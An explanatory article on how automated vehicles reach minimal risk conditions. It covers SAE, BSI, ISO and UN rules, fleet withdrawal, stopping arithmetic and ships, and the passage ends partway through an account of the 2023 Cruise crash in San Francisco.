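# Safe states, withdrawal from service and operating limits for AI-driven vehicles

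## What it means to put an AI-driven vehicle into a safe state

An AI-driven vehicle is in a safe state when it poses no unreasonable risk to its occupants or to anyone near it. A human driver who feels a tyre burst slows down, looks for a gap and pulls onto the verge, hardly thinking of this as a separate skill, but engineers have to build it as one. In the driverless taxis that Waymo runs in the United States and Baidu runs in China, the software has to recognise that it can no longer drive properly and then bring the vehicle to a place where it can wait.

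Most of the vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which engineers usually cite as J3016. It defines the "dynamic driving task" as steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road, reacting to what happens there, planning manoeuvres and signalling. The task excludes choosing the destination, waypoints and departure time. An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that can perform the whole task on a sustained basis. Driver assistance performs part of it, while a human supervises and remains the driver.

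The standard sorts systems into levels from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance. A Level 3 system drives by itself, but a person must be ready to take over when the system signals. A Level 4 system must handle its own failures without that person, within stated limits, and a Level 5 system must do so without those limits.

Those limits are the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which a system's designers intend it to work, including roads, weather, time of day and traffic. One of SAE International's examples is a truck that may drive only by day, on prescribed roads between a sea port and a distribution centre 30 miles away. A mission profile is narrower and describes a single trip that an operator sends a vehicle on, with its route, hour, speed, expected weather and load. A dispatcher can therefore send a sound vehicle on a trip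 that takes it to the edge of its ODD or beyond.

The fallback is the response when the system fails or leaves its ODD. A person may take over the driving. If the ADS responds by itself, it performs a minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM), which BSI (2023), the British standards body, describes as a manoeuvre that the driver or the system carries out to reach a minimal risk condition (MRC). An MRC is a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not go on.

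The safe state depends on the vehicle and the fault. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023) gives two examples. A car on a highway with a minor sensor fault may move to the hard shoulder, slow down gently, stop and switch on its hazard lights. A slow shuttle in a town, with damage to its forward lidar (the laser sensor that measures distances ahead), might halt at once. The car can still perceive most of its surroundings, and stopping in its lane would leave an obstacle in fast traffic. The shuttle can no longer properly measure what is ahead, and at its speed a sudden stop endangers few people behind it.

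### One fault, followed through five steps

Suppose a driverless car is travelling on a motorway when its main electrical supply fails. A complete response has five steps: detecting the fault, choosing a response, carrying out the manoeuvre, holding the safe state, and recovering.

A dead power supply is easy to detect with any monitoring circuit. Under SAE International's scheme, a Level 4 system monitors both its own performance and the condition of the vehicle. Many other triggers are less clear. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, collected nearly 30 reasons for a minimal risk manoeuvre and put them into three groups: failures and disturbances within the ODD, such as software errors, a lost radio link or flash ice; arrival at the limits of the ODD; and events that the designers did not consider. Lane markings that fade for a short stretch may need no response, and SAE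 International leaves it to the ADS to determine when such a change calls for a fallback. The system whose competence is in doubt therefore has to make that judgement. Kröger and Brettin worked through five of their reasons in two brainstorming sessions with at most eight participants, asking at each branch what the vehicle and its operator could still do. In most cases the vehicle could reach a stop safely. In some it would have driven on in breach of traffic rules or of its own design, so the two researchers ask whether somebody outside the vehicle needs to monitor it continuously. Such sessions show that this outcome is possible but do not measure how often it would occur with a real vehicle.

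*Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium, 2019) gives a working order of preference for the vehicle's response. If redundant equipment allows, the vehicle may finish its trip, perhaps at lower speed or only on certain types of road. Otherwise it should leave the traffic lane and park. If it cannot do that, it should make a controlled stop in its own path. The last resort is what SAE International calls a failure mitigation strategy, in which the ADS is incapacitated and some other function of the vehicle stops it. The car on the motorway has a backup supply but no further backup, so parking on the shoulder is the sensible choice.

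Whether the vehicle reaches the side of the road depends on the traffic. The consortium describes a nearly identical case, in which stop-and-go traffic keeps the vehicle from the side of the road until its reserve power runs low and it has to stop in its path instead. In 2019 the consortium could not say when a vehicle should give up trying to park, and it asked the developers of standards to write criteria. It did say that, at minimum, a vehicle should always be able to make a controlled stop while operating. A vehicle that can drive at about 120 km/h needs enough reserve power to brake from that speed to a standstill.

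Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, argue that a stop made without any analysis of the surroundings should not be called a minimal risk manoeuvre. Such a stop can end in a minimal risk condition, but so can any other manoeuvre. Several members of the group had earlier simulated a remotely driven vehicle that loses its connection on an urban road and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They varied the braking force and the following vehicle's reaction time, and concluded that straight-line braking was unsafe on their assumptions.

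Once the car has stopped, it has to stay where it is. The consortium asks for a way of keeping it stationary that does not depend on electrical power, which matters if the car's batteries are failing. A stopped car is still at risk, and how much depends on where it stops. According to Kröger and Brettin, a hard shoulder usually carries the least risk, especially on a motorway, whereas engineers do not usually regard a stop in a motorway lane as safe, because the traffic behind approaches so much faster. On urban and rural roads the difference in speed is smaller, and other drivers are more used to stationary vehicles. A place on the shoulder that was tolerable at first may not remain so as traffic changes.

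The rules provide the least guidance on recovery. Under European Union rules, a fully automated vehicle may leave its minimal risk condition only after an on-board operator, a remote operator or the vehicle's own checks confirm that the cause is gone. Kröger and Brettin found no detailed guidance on how the vehicle should then rejoin traffic, and none at all for when the cause persists. In their account, the remote operator can either send the vehicle back into traffic, leave it where it is, or let it "limp" to a better place, such as the next exit.

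Each of these has its own danger. The connection may drop halfway through the move, a damaged vehicle may swerve into a faster lane, and drivers who expect a stationary car to stay put may not be ready for one that sets off again. The operator has to judge these risks mainly from the vehicle's own sensor data. In the example, the backup power supply still works, so the car could drive, but with no reserve left. Kröger and Brettin write that the rules leave open how to handle this kind of partial failure, the loss of redundancy in the power supply. They add that the operator will sometimes have to choose between an unacceptable position and an unacceptable manoeuvre.

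People working remotely often assist a vehicle rather than drive it. In remote assistance, a person gives the vehicle information or advice, such as that an object in the lane is an empty bag, and the ADS keeps driving. In remote driving, the person steers and brakes in real time.

### Stopping, limping and carrying on

Engineers do not all use the terms for these behaviours in the same way. Broadly, a fail-safe system stops doing its job and enters a harmless condition when something breaks. A fail-operational system keeps enough function to continue, at least until it has finished a manoeuvre. A vehicle in degraded mode continues to operate with reduced capability, for example by driving more slowly after losing a sensor.

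*A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) reviews how automotive publications use terms such as "fail-operational" and finds overlaps and contradictions. Some publications call a system fail-operational if it keeps a core function until it reaches a defined state, while others use the term for a system that keeps working in full despite the fault. The paper proposes a taxonomy based on two quantities, operability and available performance, for a given combination of faults f. The operability o(f) is 1 if the system still provides its function and is in a safe state, 0 if it has stopped providing the function but is in a safe state, and −1 otherwise. The taxonomy compares the available performance p(f) with the nominal performance p₀, which a fault-free system should deliver.

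| Regime | Condition | Example for a whole vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-operational | o(f) = 1 and p(f) ≥ p₀ | Drives on as before, on a spare component |
| Fail-degraded | o(f) = 1 and p(f) < p₀ | Drives on at reduced speed |
| Fail-safe | o(f) = 0 | Stops driving and waits where the risk is acceptable |
| Fail-unsafe | o(f) = −1 | Cannot keep the risk acceptable |

A system that keeps only enough function to reach the shoulder is fail-operational in the looser sense of the term. Stolte and colleagues would not call it fail-operational, because its performance has dropped below nominal.

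Their worked example is a steering system with two electric motors. Motor A develops a fault and stops applying torque. The motor by itself is fail-safe. If motor B can supply the whole range of torque that the vehicle needs, the steering as a whole is fail-operational. If motor B can supply only part of that range, but still enough to drive safely, the steering is fail-degraded. The label therefore depends on which system is being described, and at what level. A vehicle that fails safely by pulling over needs parts that keep working after a fault, because it still has to steer, brake and sense its surroundings for some seconds. Some designs use a separate, simpler backup controller during that time.

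The label also applies only to faults that somebody anticipated. Stolte and colleagues note that car makers regularly assume one fault at a time, and a claim based on that assumption does not cover simultaneous faults. A crash or a flood can easily cause several at once.

A vehicle therefore needs more than one minimal risk condition. To stop on the shoulder it needs steering, sensing, power and a shoulder, and any of these may be missing. If that were the only condition allowed, a vehicle that could not reach it would have no defined behaviour. Stopping on the spot requires far less of the vehicle, but if it were the only option, every minor sensor fault on a motorway would create a stationary obstacle. In *Minimal risk condition for safety assurance of automated driving systems*, Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues (2021) argue for hierarchies of minimal risk conditions because a system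 will meet diverse kinds of degradation while it operates. According to Kröger and Brettin, Gyllenhammar and colleagues judge whether a condition is acceptable by the risk of the position, how often vehicles end up there and the rate at which somebody resolves the situation. A stop in a lane could therefore be tolerable if it is rare and a crew clears it quickly, but not if it happens every week.

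Degraded mode can have more than one level. Kröger and Brettin cite proposals for a restricted ODD that a vehicle withdraws to after losing some capability, and for very small ODDs that cover infrequent conditions, such as one that requires slower driving in freezing weather.

### The vehicle, the fleet and the trip

The responses described so far are those of a single vehicle, which acts on the road within seconds or minutes. A company that runs several hundred vehicles on the same software can also respond for all of them. SAE International's list of fleet operations tasks includes checking that vehicles are ready for service, dispatching them, authorising each trip, arranging remote assistance and disengaging the ADS at the end of service. A company that dispatches vehicles can also stop dispatching them. Withdrawal from service means that the operator or a regulator halts a fleet, or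 one part of its service, until stated conditions are met. This is the natural response to a fault that every vehicle shares, such as a software error, because one car pulling over does not protect the others. However, withdrawal is slower than a single vehicle's response, and someone must first notice that the fault is recurring.

The third option is to act on the trip through a scope restriction, which limits where, when or in what conditions a fleet may operate and so changes the mission profiles that vehicles receive. If a restriction keeps cars out of flooded streets, they do not need a manoeuvre for getting out of them. Restrictions reduce service, however, and work only for hazards that the operator can forecast or map, which excludes sudden power failures.

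The limits on trips and the manoeuvres of the individual vehicle depend on each other. Brettin and colleagues describe an automated vehicle that reaches a construction site outside its ODD and asks a remote operator to guide it through. Halfway along, the connection degrades. The operator cannot control the vehicle properly, the ADS was not designed for the site, and what the vehicle does next is undefined. It may hit a worker, or brake so hard that the vehicle behind runs into it. They propose limiting the ODD to situations from which the vehicle can reach an adequate minimal risk condition. Kröger and Brettin similarly conclude that a vehicle perhaps should not drive in an area it can handle if a minimal risk manoeuvre there would end in an unacceptable place. Applied strictly, this rule would exclude long bridges, tunnels and narrow roads without a shoulder for any vehicle that can only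 stop in its lane there. Both papers deal with fairly narrow cases, remote operation in the first and privately owned cars in the second. Kröger and Brettin warn that fleets add difficulties, for example when a shoulder does not have room for several stranded vehicles.

### What "minimal" is measured against

The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in an essay for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, argues that "minimal risk condition" covers two different ideas. The attainable condition is the best state the vehicle can reach given the limits of the road, the vehicle and the ADS. The expected condition is the state the vehicle should reach given the limits of the road and the rest of the vehicle, with no allowance for weaknesses of the ADS.

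Three of Smith's cases show when the attainable condition differs from the expected one. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, the vehicle may be physically unable to reach the shoulder, and a stop in the lane is both the attainable and the expected condition. The same is true if a blizzard suddenly makes a narrow road impassable to everyone. But if a collision with a deer destroys critical sensors, the vehicle may stop in its lane because the ADS can no longer detect whether the way to the shoulder is clear, even though the wheels, engine and road would have allowed something better. Smith accepts that stopping there may be the best this ADS can do but insists that it has still failed. In his view, the failure may even be acceptable, since safety engineering assumes that parts will break.

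He also has a logical reason for the distinction. SAE International defines Level 4 by the ability of the ADS to reach a minimal risk condition without human help. If that condition were whatever state the ADS can reach, every ADS that can stop would always reach it and would therefore be Level 4, leaving no Level 3 systems. Yet the standard example of Level 3 has long been a system that stops in its lane when the human fails to respond.

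The text of J3016 supports him. For Levels 4 and 5, it lists a stop in the current travel path as a possible minimal risk condition. For Level 3, it describes some systems that can reach the condition when there is a clear shoulder alongside but not when there is none, which makes sense only if a stop in the lane does not count at Level 3.

Smith proposes that a vehicle be expected to stop outside the active lanes unless the road or some part of the vehicle other than the ADS prevents it. A car without adequate backup power would then fall short when its main supply failed, whereas under the attainable reading its poor design lowers the standard it has to meet. He concedes that having to separate the ADS from the rest of the vehicle is a large drawback, because it is hard to say which of the two a brake actuator belongs to, particularly if the makers designed all the vehicle's systems together.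 But an investigator who wants to know why a vehicle stopped in traffic has to trace the cause to a component anyway.

Definitions of the minimal risk condition have moved away from a strict minimum. In January 2020 BSI defined it as a condition in which the likelihood of a collision is "minimised". By June the condition had only to "reduce" the risk, and SAE International uses the same verb. In practice, this means reducing the risk compared with the vehicle's other options at that moment, such as driving on. Smith's expected condition compares the outcome with what a working ADS could have achieved in the same place. Stolte and colleagues use a fixed threshold of acceptable risk and point out that a minimal risk condition may lie above it, in which case it is not a safe state. A draft of ISO 21448 equated the two terms, while the technical report ISO/TR 4804 kept them apart. A car stranded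 with a broken driveshaft in the middle lane of a motorway can meet the definitions of both SAE International and Smith while the people inside may still be in serious danger.

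## What international rules require when a vehicle cannot continue

The definitions from SAE International and BSI are not legally binding on their own. A manufacturer that wants to sell a driverless car has to meet a government's requirements, and until 2026 governments had no common rules for such vehicles. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body in which governments agree on technical rules for road vehicles, adopted the first common rules on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

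The rules come in two texts because countries approve vehicles in two ways. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement, in which an authority examines a vehicle type before it goes on sale and other member countries recognise the approval. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement, which also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that collects and summarises the Forum's papers, No. 185 covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles.

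No. 185 is not yet in force, despite the vote in June. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of it on 30 July as a draft, with the number still in square brackets. The regulation will count as adopted and take effect on the same day, at the end of January 2027, unless more than one-fifth of member countries object within six months of the notification. This timetable comes from the notification, which is the legal document. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had said the regulation was expected to enter into force in roughly one month.

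The global technical regulation follows a different procedure, which NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, explains in *Notice and Request for Comment; Proposal for a New United Nations Global* (2026). The Forum establishes the regulation by vote. Each country should then begin adopting all or part of it into national law, or explain in writing why it cannot.

Neither text by itself authorizes driverless cars to operate on the road. Countries still have to issue their own approvals, as electrive's *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) points out, and a state such as California can decide by permit where a fleet may carry passengers. Countries can also add to the common text. In January 2026, China's representative told the Forum's working party on automated vehicles that her country's regulation builds on the draft and adds more detailed provisions,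 according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026).

Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the Forum that the 2026 rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The standard is a level of safety at least equal to that of a competent human driver. A manufacturer therefore has to show why its chosen fallback manoeuvres are adequate on the roads where the vehicle will operate.

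GlobalAutoRegs summarises two European Commission drafting papers on testing. One encourages manufacturers to explain which scenarios they chose for testing the fallback response and why that number of scenarios was enough. The other would let an assessor run confirmatory tests within the ODD, at its boundary or outside it. This approach suits vehicles as different as a motorway lorry and a town shuttle, because no single prescribed manoeuvre would be right for both. It also relies heavily on the authority's ability to judge the manufacturer's argument, and two authorities could judge the same stop differently.

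### Who takes over, and when

The rules divide automated driving features into two classes. ADSF-1 features need a fallback user, a person who resumes driving on request, while ADSF-2 features do not. ADSF-1 corresponds roughly to SAE International's Level 3, and ADSF-2 to Levels 4 and 5.

According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an explanation by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, a system with an ADSF-1 feature must verify that the fallback user is ready before it hands over control. If no fallback user is available, or the user does not respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", the 2026 rules' term for a minimal risk condition. A vehicle with an ADSF-2 feature has no fallback user and must reach that condition by itself.

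A United Kingdom paper of September 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lists the events that lead to a mitigated risk condition: a collision, a fault, remote termination, departure from the ODD and a failed transition to the fallback user. Remote termination, as another British paper uses the term, disables automated driving features from a distance until someone lifts the order. Withdrawing a vehicle from service this way can therefore also trigger its safe state. An operator that disabled a whole fleet during the working day would start a fallback in every vehicle on the road, and each would need somewhere to stop.

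Rules for handing control to a human driver have proved hard to draft. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council submitted at least seven papers on the subject for one meeting in October 2026. They want the system to keep safe control until the handover is complete, to reduce its own steering and braking gradually as the person takes over, and to resume full control if the person is not driving safely. If time runs out before the person is suitably engaged, the system should end the handover and fall back to a mitigated risk condition. If there is too little time to attempt a handover, it should fall back immediately.

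The five also want to change the test of engagement, which currently includes having a hand on the steering wheel. They would require the person to be in a physical position to operate the controls, since somebody can touch the wheel while half turned towards the back seat. Their requests, made three months after the vote, suggest that the adopted text leaves much of the handover to the manufacturer.

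A vehicle with no fault may also have to fall back because it has reached the edge of its ODD. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal for the official guidance on the rules, says that features of both classes must then aim to stop in a safe location that complies with traffic rules. SAE was correcting a draft that could have let a feature without a fallback user meet a lower standard. Because the duty is only to aim for such a location, a vehicle that tries to reach a lay-by but stops in its lane has not necessarily broken it. How else the two classes should differ in falling back remains unsettled, and the drafting group removed one explanation of the matter in April 2026 because its experts had not fully explored it.

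### After the vehicle has stopped

The rules specify when a vehicle must reach a mitigated risk condition, but not how it gets there or where it ends up, as GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* explains. Under the proposed guidance, the vehicle is expected to come to a full stop with the parking brake on, possibly with hazard lights. It could stop, for example, in its own lane, on the shoulder, beyond the next highway exit or in the nearest parking spot. Such guidance can explain the requirements but cannot add to them. The working party sent a version of it to the Forum's November 2026 session.

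Those places differ greatly in risk, and the drafters had a stricter option. One proposal that GlobalAutoRegs summarises would have required a Level 3 vehicle to aim for the roadside, clear of traffic, and stop in its lane only if a severe failure made the roadside unsafe. The hazard lights would have come on in either case, and the system would have stayed unavailable until someone restarted the powertrain. An investigator could have assessed any stop in a lane by asking whether the failure was severe enough to justify it. Under the safety-case approach, the investigator has to start from what the manufacturer claimed the vehicle would do.

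The reporting rules have a similar gap. Manufacturers must report a vehicle's failure to achieve a mitigated risk condition when one was necessary. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a paper on this duty, points out that the rules require no such report when a vehicle achieves the condition in an unsafe place, a term they do not define, or comes into conflict with other traffic on the way. A car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway therefore need not be reported under this category. Collisions fall under the wider system of in-service reporting, so an accident like the one in San Francisco in 2023, when a Cruise car injured a pedestrian while pulling over, would still be reported, but a near miss or a lane blocked for an hour might not be.

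Somebody also has to be able to move the vehicle. The ADS must have strategies for detecting and responding to instructions from police officers and other road-safety agents, and British guidance gives "move out of way" as an example. A manufacturer may meet this duty by means outside the ADS, such as remote intervention or letting the officer drive. The United Kingdom's September paper lists the remaining obligations after the stop as open questions, including what the vehicle should record and report, and whether the automated feature should then deactivate.

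The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) settles some of these points for one narrow use, automated valet parking, in which a car drives itself through a parking area at no more than 30 km/h. The car must go directly to its minimal risk condition if it recognises misuse or damage to itself. If a temporary positioning error makes it appear to have left its ODD, it may continue as soon as it confirms that it is still inside. It may leave the minimal risk condition when a driver switches it to manual mode and drives it away. Such rules are easier to write for a car park than for a motorway, because traffic in a car park is slow and a driver is usually within walking distance.

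### "Minimal" and "mitigated"

The European Union still uses "minimal risk condition", and MRC can stand for either that or "mitigated risk condition". In May 2026 the drafters of the UN rules replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in a table of each text. GlobalAutoRegs records the change but gives no reason for it. One plausible reason is that nobody can prove that a stop carries the least possible risk, because they would have to compare it with everything else the vehicle could have done. "Mitigated" means only that the risk is lower than it would otherwise have been.

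Read literally, the new word sets a lower standard, because almost any controlled stop, even one in the middle lane, mitigates the risk of driving on with failed sensors. In practice the duty has probably changed little. The SAE International and BSI definitions already required only a reduction in risk, and a manufacturer still has to aim for a safe location and defend its choices in the safety case. However, the definition is still an open question in the United Kingdom.

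The word "mitigated" is closer to what Bryant Walker Smith calls the attainable condition than to what he calls the expected condition. But holding the ADS to the standard of a competent human driver may bring the expected condition back. In Smith's example, a deer knocks out a car's sensors. A competent driver would normally reach the shoulder, and an authority could reasonably ask why the ADS cannot.

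### UN Regulation No. 157 and the arithmetic of stopping

Governments had already agreed on numerical requirements for a narrower case in UN Regulation No. 157, which the Forum adopted in 2020. It covers automated lane keeping, a Level 3 function for motorways and similar roads. The regulation originally applied only up to 60 km/h, which in practice meant traffic jams. Amendments in 2022 raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes. The regulation remains in force alongside the new rules, and the working party adopted further amendments in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

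Under No. 157, the system issues a transition demand, a warning for the driver to take over, and must escalate it within four seconds. If the driver does not respond, the system must wait at least ten seconds from the start of the demand before beginning the minimal risk manoeuvre, unless a severe failure of the system or the vehicle makes waiting dangerous. The car then switches on its hazard lights and, under the regulation's original version, slows down within its lane, aiming for a deceleration of no more than 4 m/s². It may brake harder for a very short time, for example to alert the driver with a jolt, or after a severe failure. Once the car has stopped, it may not move off without manual input, and the driver cannot use the system again until the next engine start.

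A deceleration of 4 m/s² is about 40% of the acceleration due to gravity, which is firm braking but well short of an emergency stop on a dry road. At a constant deceleration a, a vehicle travelling at speed v stops in a time of v/a over a distance of v²/2a. The following figures are for the original and present speed limits of No. 157.

| Speed | Distance during the 10-second wait | Braking time at 4 m/s² | Braking distance | Total distance |
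|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 4.2 s | 35 m | 201 m |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 9.0 s | 163 m | 524 m |

The calculation assumes a level road and ignores the fraction of a second the brakes take to build up force. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so slightly more than doubling the speed makes the distance nearly five times as long. At both speeds, the car travels further during the wait for the driver than during braking.

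For a planned exit from the ODD, such as at the end of the motorway, No. 157 requires a transition demand early enough for the car to stop before that point, even if the driver never reacts. At 130 km/h, the demand must come at least 524 metres ahead, about 19 seconds before the car stops. A sudden failure cannot be planned for, so the regulation permits the system to skip the wait for the driver.

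The limit on deceleration mainly protects the traffic behind. Suppose an automated car and the car following it are both travelling at 130 km/h. If the automated car brakes at 4 m/s², and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at the same rate, a gap of 54 metres is just enough to avoid a collision. If the automated car braked at 8 m/s² and the driver behind still braked at 4 m/s², the gap would have to be 136 metres.

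The 2026 rules also include a deceleration of 4 m/s², as a threshold in an annex to the global technical regulation. In May 2026 the drafters removed the square brackets around it, which usually mark unsettled text. Unlike the figure in No. 157, it is not necessarily an upper limit on braking.

### Stopping in the lane or leaving it

ISO's *Intelligent transport systems — Minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) for automated driving* (2024), usually cited as ISO 23793-1, applies to light vehicles with Level 3 to 5 systems. It divides their minimal risk manoeuvres into stops in a traffic lane and stops on the road shoulder. This first part of the standard sets control requirements and test procedures only for the two simplest types, the straight stop (type 1) and the in-lane stop (type 2). It leaves requirements for moving out of the lane to the other parts of the series.

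A straight stop mostly requires braking, whereas an in-lane stop also requires steering to follow the lane. The two look alike on a straight road but not on a bend. If a vehicle on a bend with a radius of 1,000 metres brakes from 60 km/h at 4 m/s² while holding a straight line, it ends up about 60 centimetres from its original path, probably still in its lane. From 130 km/h, it ends up about 13 metres away, across several lanes or off the road. A straight stop is therefore a reasonable last resort for a slow shuttle, but it is dangerous for a fast car unless the road is straight.

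ISO describes the aim as stopping in the safest achievable way rather than the quickest. The vehicle should keep checking for ways to reduce the risk as it slows down, and it may switch between types of manoeuvre. Collision avoidance runs separately at the same time. The manoeuvre may break traffic rules, for example by ending in a lane where stopping is illegal. The UN guidance sets the higher goal of stopping in a safe place that complies with traffic rules, while ISO allows for vehicles that cannot meet it.

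The standard also distinguishes a minimal risk manoeuvre from an ordinary pause. A vehicle that waits for conditions to change while it remains within its ODD is still performing the driving task. Once a minimal risk manoeuvre has begun, however, the ADS cannot return to normal operation automatically. This restriction prevents a faulty system from wrongly classifying itself as recovered and driving on, but it also means that a false alarm on a motorway can leave a working car stationary in traffic.

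ISO 23793-1 leaves out how a system detects its failures and decides to start the manoeuvre, because the industry has no general agreement on how to classify the many possible causes. This is a large omission because the cause often determines which manoeuvre is still possible. BSI collected views from companies and other organisations that work on automated vehicles. Its *Enabling safe adoption of automated vehicles through best practice* concludes that current standards do not cover the variety of situations on real roads. It raises the need for a framework that uses the triggering event to help select the response with the lowest overall risk.

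Whether a car can safely reach the shoulder, rather than stop in its lane, depends partly on what triggered the stop. Stopping in its lane from 130 km/h takes nine seconds and requires the brakes and some steering. To stop on the shoulder, the car might slow to 80 km/h at 2 m/s², spend ten seconds checking for a gap and crossing over, and then brake to a standstill at 3 m/s². That takes about 24 seconds and 500 metres, during which the car has to see what is beside and behind it as well as ahead. It can probably do this after a fault in a single camera. After losing all the sensors on the side facing the shoulder, it would have to cross without seeing what is there, and may hit a broken-down car or a person standing on the shoulder.

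Once the car has stopped, it is safer on the shoulder than in the lane. If 1,000 vehicles an hour use the lane and a recovery crew needs half an hour, about 500 drivers will come up behind a car stranded there and have to brake or steer around it. With the same reaction time as before and hard braking at 7 m/s², a driver at 130 km/h needs about 147 metres to stop, which is farther than drivers can see at many bends or crests. A car on the shoulder is still close to fast traffic, but nobody has to brake or steer to avoid it. If the vehicle can still sense and steer, driving for the extra 15 seconds or so to reach the shoulder is therefore usually worth the risk. If it cannot, stopping in the lane is safer, even though the car ends up in a worse place.

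### Ships, which cannot simply stop

A ship cannot pull over to the side of a road, and it drifts if it loses power. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has been drafting a code for maritime autonomous surface ships, which include remotely controlled ships and ships that navigate themselves. In June 2025, its Maritime Safety Committee confirmed a timetable under which it would adopt a voluntary code in May 2026 and a mandatory code by July 2030, with the mandatory code entering into force in January 2032. The voluntary stage is meant to give governments and shipowners experience with the code before it becomes mandatory.

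Drafts of the code use an "operational envelope", which is much like a car's ODD, and fallback states that the ship enters when it can no longer stay within that envelope. A ship needs more than one fallback state because the right one depends on where it is. Near a port it might anchor. In open water it might hold its position or steam slowly on a safe heading. In a narrow channel, where stopping would block other traffic, it might have to continue to the end with reduced capability.

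Ships are slow to stop. The IMO's manoeuvring standards generally allow 15 ship lengths for a full-astern stop, which is 4.5 kilometres for a 300-metre ship. Once stopped, the ship drifts with the wind and current. At one knot, a ship waiting six hours for a tug drifts six nautical miles, or about 11 kilometres, which can be enough to put it aground near a coast.

The ship needs propulsion, steering, reliable position data and electrical power to hold its position, and the fault that triggered the fallback may have disabled any of these. A car's parking brake works without power for as long as necessary, but the closest equivalent on a ship is the anchor, which is useless in deep water. A ship without a crew therefore needs enough spare power and propulsion to stay in place for hours, until a tug or a boarding party arrives.

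## Cruise in San Francisco, 2023: a pullover that injured a pedestrian

Cruise, which ran driverless taxis in San Francisco, had programmed its cars to pull over out of traffic after many kinds of collision. On the night of 2 October 2023, one of them ran over a pedestrian, stopped, and then drove forward to pull over, with the woman still underneath. She survived with severe injuries. Cruise withdrew all its driverless cars from service before the end of the month.

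After the crash, Cruise and General Motors, which owned about 79% of Cruise, hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to examine what Cruise had told regulators. Cruise also hired an engineering consultancy, Exponent, to find the technical cause. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with the California Public Utilities Commission, which issues permits for paid passenger services. The reports are the most detailed public account of the crash, but both firms were working for Cruise, and the lawyers interviewed no regulators. Stanford CIS (2024) points out that Exponent is known for working with defendants and that its analysis is heavily redacted.

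### The crash, second by second

The Cruise car, which had no passengers, was waiting at a red light in the right-hand lane, with a human-driven Nissan in the lane to its left. Both moved off when the light turned green. A woman then stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way.

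The times below come from Exponent and are measured from the moment the Cruise car touched her. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, read the first two speeds from Exponent's graphs.

| Time | Event | Speed of the Cruise car |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 s | The woman enters the crosswalk | 5.5 mph (9 km/h) |
| −5.3 s | She leaves the Cruise car's lane | 13.5 mph (22 km/h) |
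| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph, without braking | 17.6 mph (28 km/h) |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, when the car is about 6.6 m from the point of impact | 18.4 mph (30 km/h) |
| −0.25 s | The car's software sends braking and steering commands | 19.1 mph (31 km/h) |
| 0 s | The front bumper hits her | 18.6 mph (30 km/h) |
| 0.23 s | The left front wheel runs over her | Braking |
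| 1.78 s | The car stops | 0 |
| 1.83 s | The pullover begins | Up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h) |
| 5.8 s | A mismatch in wheel speeds triggers another stop | Slowing |
| 8.8 s | The car comes to rest | 0 |

The car dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 metres) as it pulled over. In its suspension order, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV, 2023) gives the same distance and a top speed of 7 mph. The car stopped with its left rear tyre on her legs. The Nissan's driver had fled.

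Exponent calculated that the car could have missed her only by requesting full braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact, which was the moment she landed. No system can react instantly, but Koopman notes that the car took about half a second and that even a slightly faster response would probably have reduced her injuries. Exponent adds that the car might have hit her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision, but this is hard to reconcile with its own figures. The Nissan struck her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did, when the Cruise car was still about 23 metres from the point of impact. Even if the Cruise car had waited a full second before braking, it should have stopped several metres short.

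The car had been tracking both the Nissan and the woman, and 4.8 seconds before impact its predicted paths for the two were consistent with a collision. But its planning software checked only whether either would enter the car's path, not whether they might hit each other. Koopman also criticises the car for accelerating throughout the 2.6 seconds that the woman was crossing its lane, since California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

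### Why the car moved again

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the defect notice it filed with NHTSA, describes how the car responded to a collision. The software's Collision Detection Subsystem assessed what the car had hit, where on the car the impact was and how severe it seemed. Based on this assessment, the car pulled over in many cases and stayed where it was in others.

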